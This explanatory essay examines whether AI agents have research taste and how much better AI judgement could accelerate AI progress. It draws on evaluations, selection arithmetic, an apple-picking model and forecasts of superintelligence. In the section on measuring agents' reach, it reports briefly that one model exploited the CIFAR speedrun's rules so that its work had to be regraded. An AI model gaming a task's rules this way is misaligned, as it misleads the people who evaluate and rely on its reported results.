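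The test had no human control group. The original authors spent far longer on their papers, and nobody knows what they would have achieved in six days. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. Two questions are too few to show how often agents fail at such work. The instructions required a paper, so an agent with no good result had a reason to write up a negative one.

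The choice of model also matters. Opus 5.5 has since done much better than Opus 4.8 in TasteVal. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw most of the same mistakes. However, this agent found a real dataset to test on and ran out of money instead of leaving it unspent. They plan to test newer models.

Opus 4.8 did nearly as well as the experts in TasteVal, where it received a score after each attempt, but it stopped too early in the shadow evaluation, where it had to decide for itself what counted as progress. This difference fits Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that hiding the score roughly halved the efficiency of two other Claude models.

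### New methods for problems with a score

Agents have a much better record when they can measure success. In Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, agents designed methods that scored far higher than those of two human researchers. This is the best evidence here that agents can find methods people have missed, but the agents put in many more hours, so the experiment doesn't compare ideas alone. An agent that can check many guesses against a score also needs less insight than a researcher who can test only a few.

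In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), an essay on the shadow evaluations, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to make fast progress on measurable goals such as efficiency. They doubt that this will lead to explosive progress, a view they were already known for, but concede that open-ended research may not be essential. The speedrun gives that possibility some support, since simple changes produced most of its gains. However, it started with the transformer, the most important idea, which somebody had already come up with.

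A laboratory could try to score open-ended research by having an AI reviewer grade each draft. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer could be used to train better research agents. Their AI reviewers correctly rejected both of the agents' drafts, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Zhang and colleagues tested the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the tools available in the shadow evaluations, on 200 papers written by people. Based on their reading of its reviews, it would have accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of those that ICLR rejected. It was also the most lenient tool in the shadow evaluations, and both agents gave its favourable reviews too much weight. Training agents to get good reviews from a tool like this would probably improve their presentation more than their ideas.

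## Can better judgement make up for a lack of human ideas?

Models rarely invent anything, but they can produce thousands of ordinary ideas. A good researcher may have only a handful of ideas a month, so a model that picks well from a much longer list might replace her as a source of ideas. For this to work, the model has to recognize its best ideas, and the list has to include the ones the laboratory needs.

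### The arithmetic of selection

A simple statistical model shows how far good choices can replace good ideas. It is only an illustration, because nobody knows how much research ideas really vary in value. Suppose their values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An AI system proposes n ideas and gives each a score, and the laboratory tries the one with the highest score. The system's judgement is the correlation r between its scores and the true values, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. On average, the chosen idea is better than a typical one by:

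gain = r × E(n)

E(n) is the expected value of the best of n ideas. It grows slowly, from 1.54 for ten ideas to 2.51 for a hundred and 3.85 for ten thousand.

| Number of ideas | Gain at r = 0.3 | Gain at r = 0.6 | Gain at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 2.31 | 3.85 |

In this model, a system with r = 0.3 picks the better of two random ideas 60% of the time, and one with r = 0.6 picks it 70% of the time. The tests described earlier suggest that both values of r are plausible for current AI systems. With 100 ideas to choose from, doubling r from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the gain from 0.75 to 1.5, while increasing the number of ideas to 10,000 at r = 0.3 raises it only to 1.16. The system with r = 0.3 would need about two million ideas to match what the system with r = 0.6 gets from 100.

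The ideas also have to differ from one another. The 2024 agent that wrote 4,000 ideas per topic produced only about 200 distinct ones. At r = 0.3, this duplication would reduce its gain from 1.09 to 0.82.

A researcher may have ideas that are, on average, one standard deviation better than the AI system's. If she has five ideas and chooses among them with r = 0.6, her choice is worth 1 + 0.6 × 1.16 = 1.70. An AI system with equally good judgement could match her with about 300 ideas, which it could write in minutes. If the system's r were 0.3, it would need tens of millions. Many ordinary ideas can therefore replace a few good ones, but only if the system's judgement is about as good as hers.

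### Trying everything

A laboratory with no judgement at all can match the last column of the table if it can run every experiment and the results are reliable. By trying all 100 ideas and keeping the best, it gains 2.51, over three times as much as a system that picks one with r = 0.3. If the laboratory instead runs only ten ideas, selected from the 100 by the system with r = 0.3, the best of them is worth about 2.0, which is still more than a system with fairly good judgement gains by picking one.

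Karpathy's tuning run is an example of many quick experiments substituting for taste. Fortune reports that his agent ran 700 experiments in two days, though The Decoder says the run took a single night. According to Cunningham and Shetty, each experiment trained a small model for about five minutes on one H100 chip, and the agent kept about 20 changes. It adjusted constants in the optimizer, added a multiplier to one of the model's calculations and even changed the random seed. Karpathy said the result wasn't groundbreaking research yet, but that the adjustments were real and worked together.

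More than 97% of the agent's attempts failed, but this hardly mattered because each one cost so little. Seven hundred five-minute runs use about 58 hours of chip time, or roughly $150 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. If each experiment needed a thousand chips for ten days, the same search would cost $420 million. A laboratory would then want to know which 20 experiments to run, and the agent's method offers no way to choose them. Searching without judgement also risks mistaking luck for improvement, as may have happened with the seed change.

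### Ranking experiments before running them

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested whether a model's judgement can save compute when an agent doesn't have enough to run everything. Their agent repeatedly modified its best solution so far and ran the result. When assisted by a judge model, the agent wrote 15 candidates at each step, the judge compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. One version of the judge only read the plans, the code and the earlier results. Another could also run pilot experiments, with a limit of five minutes, before choosing.

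The same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote and judged the candidates, so the assisted agent had no stronger source of ideas. Each agent had 24 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip for each of 20 machine learning tasks, and Foster and colleagues repeated every run ten times. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the worst score any agent had produced and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent chose among 15 candidates | Final score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
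|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| A model read them | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| A model read them and ran pilots | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| It ran all 15, with only the winner's time counted | 0.748 | not reported |

Judgement therefore saved more than a third of the computing time. The average gain is fairly secure, but a single run is far from certain to show it. A randomly chosen run of either assisted agent beat a randomly chosen run of the unassisted one about 59% of the time, and both confidence intervals have lower bounds barely above 50%.

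The last row is the best test of whether judgement can substitute for ideas, because it gives the agent nearly perfect judgement about the next step. The score still rises by only 0.064. The judge that read the candidates achieved about 42% of that possible gain, and the judge with pilots about 70%. To get much closer to the best published results, the agent would need better candidates or a different way of searching, such as one that sometimes keeps an unpromising solution because it could lead to a better one.

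Short experiments improved the choices more than extra thought did. In a separate test on 1,000 pairs of earlier solutions, GPT-5 and two other leading models picked the better one 65–67% of the time just by reading them. Accuracy rose to 79% with five minutes of pilot experiments and to 84% with four hours. The test left out near-ties, so accuracy would be lower across all pairs. Designing a pilot also takes some taste. Pilots without the learning-rate schedule (the plan for changing the size of the model's updates during training) were less accurate, because the full solutions often depended on it.

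The assisted agents also set what Foster and colleagues believe are new records on two of the tasks, and neither record required a new kind of idea. One agent fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions with the labels shuffled, then averaged the model's answers over different orders. Another had a model solve each arithmetic problem ten times and take a majority vote. Choosing well among familiar methods can evidently beat published results, at least on small benchmarks that few people are still trying to improve.

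In a longer project, judgement also includes deciding how far to trust a result and when to return to an old idea. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, compared 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents had no internet access and ran for up to eight or nine days on eight H200 chips. They started at 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, while Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

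Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models came up with the same winning ideas and differed mainly in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or mistook a bug in their code for evidence against it. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and retried failed ideas after the rest of the method had changed. When Fable ran out of single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

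This is the best evidence that better judgement can make up for a lack of human ideas, because models with similar ideas got very different results. The evidence is limited, though, because the agents had to find methods that resembled published ones and may have remembered some of them from training. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued the most promising, so the best scores partly reflect luck.

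### When the best idea is not on the list

Selection can't find an idea that nobody has proposed. Prime Intellect tested this limit in an earlier project, described in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Over two weeks, agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 training runs. They combined and tuned known methods to reach 2,930 steps, beating a human record of 2,990. In one part of the project, every idea had to pass a novelty check. Many of the agents' ideas passed, but none improved on the baseline.

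The failure can't be blamed entirely on the ideas. Prime Intellect saw the agents make mistakes that can make good ideas fail, such as trying a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate. A better experimenter might have made one of the novel ideas work. But if all of them were bad, even perfect testing wouldn't have helped, and the experiment doesn't show whether any were good.

The earlier arithmetic changes if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. A normal distribution has few extreme values, so a hundred times as many ideas makes the best one only about 1.5 times as good. Suppose instead that the chance of an idea being worth more than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. A typical idea is then worth 1.4, the best of 100 is worth about 18 on average, and the best of 10,000 about 177. Proposing more ideas is much more useful in this case, as long as the laboratory can recognize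 the best one.

Better judgement can make up for a lack of human ideas only if the AI system can produce exceptionally good ideas at all. If none of its ideas is worth more than 10, even the best of a billion is worth at most 10. A person who rarely has a good idea, but occasionally has one worth 200, would contribute more over the years than the system could. Ordinary tests of judgement wouldn't reveal this weakness, because they rarely include an idea that good.

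### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty wrote down a model for exactly this problem. They compare research on a method to picking apples from a tree. An agent is a cheap, fast robot that can reach only the lower branches, while people are slower but can reach the whole tree. With slightly different symbols from theirs, the share of apples left on the tree is:

apples left = λ × e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ) × e^(−hH)

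λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach. H and A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds apples that are still on the tree. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick. The second is the high apples, which only people can pick, so it doesn't contain A.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 apples, the robot can reach 60 of them, and it picks ten times as fast as a person for the same money (a = 1 and h = 0.1).

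1. Spending starts with the robot. After one unit of money, it has picked 38 apples, while a person would have picked fewer than ten.
2. The low apples become scarce, so each further unit buys less. After about 2.6 units, another dollar spent on a person becomes more useful than another dollar spent on the robot. About 44 apples are left, 40 of them out of its reach.
3. The laboratory now pays people to pick. Each unit spent on them still removes about 10% of the apples that are left, the same proportion as before the robot arrived.
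4. Spending the first 2.6 units again on the robot would pick only four more apples, while people would pick about ten for the same money.

The robot has saved money, since people alone would have needed about 8.1 units to do the same work, but the saving happens only once. In this model, progress jumps when a new generation of agents arrives, then people advance at their old rate until a more capable agent appears. The standard economic models predict a lasting acceleration because they treat agents either as a boost to every researcher or as extra researchers. Cunningham and Shetty expect actual progress to look smoother than a series of jumps, since new AI models appear often and human discoveries give agents new things to improve.

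Better judgement can change the model in two ways. If it helps agents waste less money on bad experiments, it raises their picking rate, a, but they still leave the same 40 apples. If it lets them carry out ideas that were previously too difficult, it raises their reach, λ. When λ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the agents can clear all but 11 apples before people have to take over, a point that people alone would have needed about 22 units of money to reach. Extending the agents' reach is therefore far more valuable than making them pick faster.

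In the model, agents can also drive progress on their own. Suppose the next generation's reach grows with the number of apples picked so far. If raising the reach by one centimetre exposes three apples, and each adds half a centimetre to the next generation's reach, then one centimetre leads to another 1.5 and progress continues. If it exposes only one apple, the gains shrink and progress stops. Progress without people therefore depends on how many simple improvements remain just above the agents' current reach, which nobody has counted.

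A weakness of the model is that it defines a low apple as any improvement an agent can find, so it can fit any result after the fact unless somebody measures the agents' reach separately. It also leaves out experiment compute and assumes that finding one improvement doesn't reveal another, whereas the invention of the Muon optimizer gave people and agents many new settings to tune.

### Measuring how far agents can reach

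One way to measure agents' reach is to find how much time people need to overtake them. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* found that agents built on an earlier generation of models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all beat human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts were ahead, and they kept improving quickly after that.

In July 2026 METR proposed expressing the crossing point in money, as an agent's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which the agent and a person would improve a method by the same amount. A smaller budget is better spent on the agent, and a larger one on the person. In the apple tree example, with its invented numbers, the horizon would be about nine units.

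METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun. Drawing on interviews with two prolific contributors and estimates by a language model, it estimated that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. Six models then worked from a March 2026 record for up to five days each, with budgets of about $10,000 covering both the model and the chips. The only improvements GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found were due to chance. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, a horizon of $2,300.

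These horizons are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the speedrun. They are also very uncertain. If a 1% improvement costs a person $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The human figure leaves out chips, while experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' spending. METR thinks a better setup would make the agents much cheaper but wouldn't greatly change the horizon or how far they get, since their progress had largely flattened out. The apple-picking model predicts the same result when agents pick faster without reaching higher.

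Newer models do seem to make more progress. In a contest to train an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset as quickly as possible, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable cut the time by 7.6%, from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, by training on smaller versions of the images. Some of Fable's apparent progress also came from exploiting the rules, so people had to regrade its work. METR's horizons are therefore out of date for the best models, though the pattern they describe may still be correct.

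### Can experience produce taste?

People acquire taste largely by running experiments and seeing what happens, so taste and engineering speed are less separate than the arguments so far assume. If AI systems learn in the same way, faster engineering would give them more experience, which would improve their judgement. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* describes how laboratories might train a model to learn which ideas tend to work, by using reinforcement learning on the whole process from idea to code to experiment to result.

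There is some evidence that models can learn judgement from results. Training on the outcomes of published experiments greatly improved models' ability to pick the better of two methods. Foster and colleagues found that their judge chose more accurately when it saw more of the agent's earlier solutions and scores from the same project, and that its choices were more often right when it cited previous evidence in its reasons. AI systems have an advantage over people in learning this way, because a laboratory could train one model on the records of every experiment its staff and agents have run.

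Faster coding gives a team more experience only where coding is what slows experiments down. Suppose an experiment takes five days to code and five to run. Instant coding would double the number of results the team sees in a year, from about 36 to 73. If it takes one day to code and 60 to run, the team gets about six results a year either way. A laboratory needs good judgement most in the second situation, where each run is slow. A model could instead learn from thousands of small runs, but it might then become good at choosing changes that help only small models.

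The quality of the problem itself is even harder to learn from results. As *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* points out, evidence about which ideas are good is sparse and arrives long after someone has them. Taste can also go out of date, since a feel for what improves one architecture may be misleading for the next.

More experience doesn't always speed up discovery, either. The two speedrun contributors told METR that their tools and intuition had improved with practice, but that each improvement still took as long to find because the remaining ideas were harder to find. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Researchers may therefore need to keep improving their taste just to maintain the same pace.

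### People and AI working together

A laboratory can use both human ideas and AI judgement. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that the quickest gains come from combining people and AI so that researchers get results sooner. AI can write the code, start and monitor the runs, and look for bugs and odd results, while people supply the taste. Laboratories can train models for these tasks more easily than for whole research projects, because the tasks offer plenty of examples and clear measures of success. If this argument is right, the modest results of agents working alone would be a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research.

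During Prime Intellect's 10,000-run project, people were publishing new optimizers for the same contest, including one called Contra-Muon. Both agents built their best methods around it, tuned the combination and briefly took the record. Prime Intellect concluded that the agents needed new human records to keep improving. By August the best human result was 2,600 steps, well ahead of the agents' 2,930, though the people who set it may have had help from AI.

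At OpenAI, AI seems to have also begun contributing ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) covers the company's November report. The researchers who pretrained GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released that month, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

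For both models, the researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Some staff said the agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up. One was not confident that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. These are recollections, and it is hard to say who had an idea that came out of a conversation. But people who remember events in their own favour would be more likely to understate Codex's part than exaggerate it.

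Researchers value the help they get from coding agents. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These trades were hypothetical, but if the second answer is roughly right, researchers think a team of six with agents would get about as much done as a team of ten without them.

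None of this directly tests whether people and AI together do better than either alone. METR thinks they probably do when people use AI sensibly, but notes some evidence that people do worse with AI than without it. A fair test would give people, agents and mixed teams the same research problem and the same total budget, including wages, model use and chips. In the apple-picking model, a mixed team should have the clearest advantage on long projects, where agents alone run out of ideas they can reach and people alone spend much of their time on improvements agents could have found cheaply.

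## How much would better AI judgement speed up AI progress?

If a laboratory's AI systems choose better experiments, it learns more from the same chips and improves its methods faster. Better methods produce more capable AI systems, which may choose even better experiments. This loop can speed up or fade, depending on how much each improvement adds to the systems' judgement and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

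The AI Futures Model quantifies this loop. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and two colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in December 2025. It replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, their scenario of very fast AI progress. The new model put the automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor, partly because the earlier model left out experiment compute and didn't properly account for ideas getting harder to find. Kokotajlo and Lifland each choose their own settings, so their forecasts differ.

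### Three stages of automation

The first stage ends when AI becomes an automated coder, able to replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff while using at most 5% of the project's compute. To estimate when this will happen, the modellers extend the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete at a given success rate. They then adjust for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with its own development, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

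In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, and AI can do all the research without people. Coding takes little effort by then, so the length of the stage depends on how badly the project needs more chips, how good AI's taste already is and how fast it improves. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The modellers define superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the typical professional, in virtually all intellectual work.

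The same equations apply in all three stages. The most important one for taste is:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput, the amount of experimental work the project gets done, depends on coding labour and experiment compute. In the central settings, these are mild complements with an elasticity of about 0.87. The model also includes a penalty for working in parallel, so a hundred times the coding labour counts as only ten times. Faster coding therefore helps less and less as compute runs short, while doubling taste always doubles research effort.

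### From human taste to AI taste

The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. In the central settings, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7. With the same chips and coders, a team of such researchers would do 3.7 times as much effective research as a team of median researchers. Each additional standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

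AI's taste is measured on the same scale and rises by a fixed number of standard deviations with each doubling of effective compute. AI replaces any researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the project's taste is the average across the team. Suppose a project has five researchers with tastes of 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.5 and 3, for an average of 1.36. An AI with a taste of 1 replaces the two weakest and raises the average to 1.5, a gain of about 10%. An AI with a taste of 3 replaces the four weakest and raises the average to 3. The benefit is small at first and grows quickly as AI approaches the level of the best researchers.

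The modellers say that only some of their settings come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo, for example, isn't sure whether an automated coder needs a time horizon of one month or 100 years. The 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour could speed up research is 2 to 201 times. The modellers estimated how fast AI's taste improves from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that before TasteVal, forecasters had to rely on expert judgement for such settings.

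### When would taste alone cause an acceleration?

The fastest simulations usually contain a taste-only singularity, in which improvements in research taste alone make capability double faster and faster. A simplified version of the model, with chips and coding labour held fixed, shows when this happens. In it, S is the efficiency of the methods and T is the AI's research taste, and both start at 1.

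1. Taste grows with efficiency, so T = S^m. If m is 0.5, methods that are four times as efficient produce AI with twice the taste.
2. Ideas get harder to find as methods improve, so the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to T/S^β. If β is 0.5 and taste stays the same, methods that are four times as efficient improve at half the percentage rate.
3. Substituting the first equation into the second makes the growth rate proportional to S^(m − β).

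If m is larger than β, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and growth accelerates. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^−(m − β) times as long as the one before. This is 0.87 times as long when m − β = 0.2, and 1.15 times as long when m − β = −0.2. The table shows the result if the first doubling takes a year.

| m − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
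| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years. The full model includes limits on taste and intelligence, so growth eventually slows.

The modellers report their results in doublings of research speed, not of efficiency. If only taste is improving, research speed doubles whenever taste does, and each doubling takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last. Lifland's central settings in December 2025 imply an m of about 0.25 and a β of about 0.32, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last and there is no singularity. But the margin is small, since m would equal β if the best researchers had 5.3 times the median researcher's taste instead of 3.7 and everything else stayed the same.

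A single improvement in taste speeds up progress only temporarily, so a lasting acceleration requires taste to keep improving. With Lifland's β and a fixed supply of chips and coders, doubling taste once would double the rate of progress at first, but progress would have slowed to its original rate by the time efficiency had grown about ninefold.

### What do the simulations forecast?

Because the settings are so uncertain, the modellers run thousands of simulations with different values. A taste-only singularity occurred in 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings from December 2025 and in 51% with Kokotajlo's from August 2026. The higher figure may partly reflect a difference between the two forecasters rather than stronger evidence for a singularity.

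Progress can be very fast without a taste-only singularity because compute and coding also improve in the full model. In 43% of Lifland's simulations, AI went from automated coder to superintelligence within three years. Lifland himself put the probability higher, at 60%, because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production, and because a project with plentiful AI labour could move to research that needs less compute.

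Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much their measurements would change Kokotajlo's forecast. His settings imply that taste doubles roughly every 8 points on the ECI. In TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. They put the faster rate into the model and ran 10,000 simulations.

| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
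| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The forecast is so sensitive because about half of Kokotajlo's simulations already pass the test, so m is close to β in his typical simulation. Going from 8 points per doubling to 4.6 makes m about 1.7 times as large. In a simulation that was exactly on the border, each doubling of research speed would then take about three-quarters as long as the last. The median date moves by only 1.6 years, partly because many simulations reach superintelligence fairly soon even without a singularity.

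Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts", because they depend on four assumptions:

- Taste will keep doubling every 4.6 ECI points for as long as the forecast runs, including far above human level.
- The parts of taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate.
- Kokotajlo's other settings are correct.
- Taste improves as much per ECI point in frontier research as it does in TasteVal's 40-hour projects on one chip.

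The first assumption is questionable even within the human range. The 95% interval for TasteVal's rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original setting of about 8. Before December 2025 the multiplier doubled only every 15.7 points, and the final scores in TasteVal show no clear acceleration. The measurement is a good reason to take fast improvement in taste more seriously, but the data are also consistent with Kokotajlo's setting.

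The AI Futures Model and TasteVal also measure the effect of taste in different units. Doubling taste doubles research effort in the AI Futures Model, but only halves chip time in TasteVal. These are equivalent only if running experiments takes up nearly all of a project's time. That may be true once coding is automatic and cheap, but it's less likely while people still spend days planning experiments and discussing the results.

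### The economists' threshold

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks a broader question. Could more capable AI keep accelerating progress through any kind of help with research, without any growth in human staff or computing power? Its authors call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI gain from better methods > 1

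The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1. Better methods add about 6.5 ECI points each time efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 4.5 points per doubling. The research gain per point must therefore be more than 1/6.5 = 0.154, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. This test is like m > β, but it includes everything AI adds to research, not just taste.

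The paper estimates the actual gain from the fourfold increase in output that Anthropic's staff reported in early 2026, compared with no clear evidence of any gain when Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic's best model in the comparison scores 16 ECI points higher than the one released alongside Claude Code:

ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point

This is just under 60% of the threshold, so each round of improvement would lead to a smaller one. The true gain may be even lower, because the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate and research requires chips as well as staff. But each ECI point probably helps more now than it did in early 2025. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would be 0.17 per point, which is above the threshold.

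The threshold is just as uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess is that methods become about ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 0.07, below the paper's estimate of 0.09. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

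### Adding taste to the calculation

The paper leaves research taste to future work. In its model, a better AI system gets more research done with each unit of compute that goes into running AI researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn add a second benefit, which is that better experimental taste lets a laboratory learn more from each unit of experiment compute. Their calculation amounts to:

research gain per ECI point = γ × share of spending on AI researchers + 0.151 × share of spending on experiments that AI directs

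The number 0.151 is TasteVal's doubling rate converted into growth per ECI point (ln(2)/4.6). The return to researcher quality, γ, measures how much more work a better AI researcher does with the same compute. The paper estimates γ at between 0.15 and 0.3, based on studies of how far extra training can replace extra thinking when a model answers questions. The table applies the formula to three ways of dividing a research budget. Only the values in bold are above the threshold of 0.154.

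| Humans / AI researchers / experiments | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / ½ / ½ | 0.151 | **0.201** | **0.226** |
| ⅓ / ½ / ⅙ | 0.100 | 0.150 | **0.175** |
| ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 0.100 | 0.134 | 0.150 |

In a fully automated laboratory, the acceleration sustains itself if γ is more than about 0.21, almost regardless of how the laboratory divides its money between AI researchers and experiments. Most of the paper's range is above this threshold. Taste makes the difference in the first row, because without the second term the values would be 0.075, 0.125 and 0.15, all below the threshold.

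If a third of the budget still goes to human researchers, the acceleration sustains itself only in the upper half of the range for γ. Once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget, it doesn't sustain itself anywhere in the range. The calculation uses the strict assumption that better AI doesn't make human researchers more productive, although AI already helps them. But it correctly shows that a laboratory can't get the full benefit of AI's taste until AI directs the experiments. At OpenAI, people still decide which ideas and results to pursue, so the favourable result for full automation doesn't apply to its current research.

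Jaffe and Sherburn must also assume that γ doesn't already include experimental taste. This is reasonable if γ measures only how much compute a model needs to answer a question, but less so if some of those answers are plans for experiments. The statistical uncertainty matters more. TasteVal's 95% interval around 0.151 runs from 0.08 to 0.22. At the low end, a fully automated laboratory that divided its budget equally would need a γ of about 0.23 instead of 0.16.

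### Leaders and averages

The AI Futures Model averages taste over all researchers, but in a real lab a few people set the direction for everyone else. In the example of five researchers, the one with a taste of 3 might choose the problems that all five work on. Replacing the two weakest with AI would then improve the project less than the model predicts, while replacing the leader with a better AI would improve it far more, because everyone's work would benefit. Progress might therefore depend more on when AI surpasses the few people who make the big decisions than on when it matches a typical researcher.

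The modellers accept this criticism. They had planned to use something other than a simple average but ran out of time. They say a realistic version would be complicated because it would have to track how much experiment compute each person and AI system controls. The model also leaves out the possibility that human and AI taste work better together than separately. If they do, moderately good AI judgement could have a larger effect than the model estimates, especially if AI notices mistakes that a leader misses.

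Another objection is that the model extrapolates far beyond the human range. It assumes that each standard deviation of taste multiplies the value of research by the same factor, so an AI system nine standard deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median researcher's taste. No human has come near that level. The modellers reply that the full model limits taste, so that it grows more slowly than this at high levels. Within the human range, they point to a survey of 12 people whose answers suggest that a standard deviation is worth about as much near the top as elsewhere. They warn against putting much weight on such a small survey, and it can't settle what happens far beyond the best humans.

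Kokotajlo himself trusts the model less for what happens after coding is automated than for how long automating it will take. In December 2025 he thought that disagreements over how to model this later period mattered more than evidence about particular settings. If he is right, the jump from 51% to 88% could be misleading even if TasteVal's rate is accurate.

### Problem choice, scale and new ideas

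TasteVal doesn't measure skill at choosing problems, and slower progress in that skill could cancel most of TasteVal's effect on the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that overall taste is the geometric average of experimental taste and skill at choosing problems. If experimental taste doubles every 4.6 ECI points and skill at choosing problems doubles every 15.7, overall taste doubles every 7.1 points, close to Kokotajlo's original setting. If skill at choosing problems doesn't improve at all, overall taste doubles every 9.2 points, which is slower than he assumed.

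Kokotajlo's reply is partly a guess that research taste will also be improving significantly by the time AI agents make coding ten times faster. In the model with his December 2025 settings, AI reaches that coding speed in May 2030, when it has the taste of a median researcher at an AI company. His guess is plausible if choosing good problems depends on the same general abilities as coding and designing experiments, but less so if it takes years of feedback on which projects mattered.

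Both models also measure progress in methods as if it could replace training compute, but Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important methods help more as models grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case where better methods improve AI only if there is enough training compute to use them. AI researchers with excellent taste would then discover methods that their laboratory couldn't fully use until it had more chips. The paper also points out that AI might accelerate in the narrow abilities that help with research on algorithms while improving much more slowly at other work. A laboratory's methods could then improve rapidly while it approached superintelligence more slowly.

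Finally, continued progress may need ideas of a kind that AI hasn't yet produced. Models invented nothing in TasteVal, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if the easy improvements run out. The AI Futures Model accounts for ideas getting harder to find, but only as a gradual increase in the research effort each improvement requires. It doesn't include improvements that AI can't reach however many experiments it runs, which the apple-picking model represents as high branches.

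Kokotajlo doubts most claims that current methods have reached a limit, because AI has overcome so many supposed limits over the past decade. He considers two remaining ones plausible: AI can't keep learning during use as people do, and it needs far more data than people to learn the same thing. But he thinks much larger versions of current systems might automate nearly all AI research without solving either problem, and would then find the missing ideas themselves. This argument fails if AI needs one of those ideas before it can take over the research. People would then have to find the idea or help AI find it, and better judgement about familiar methods may not help much.
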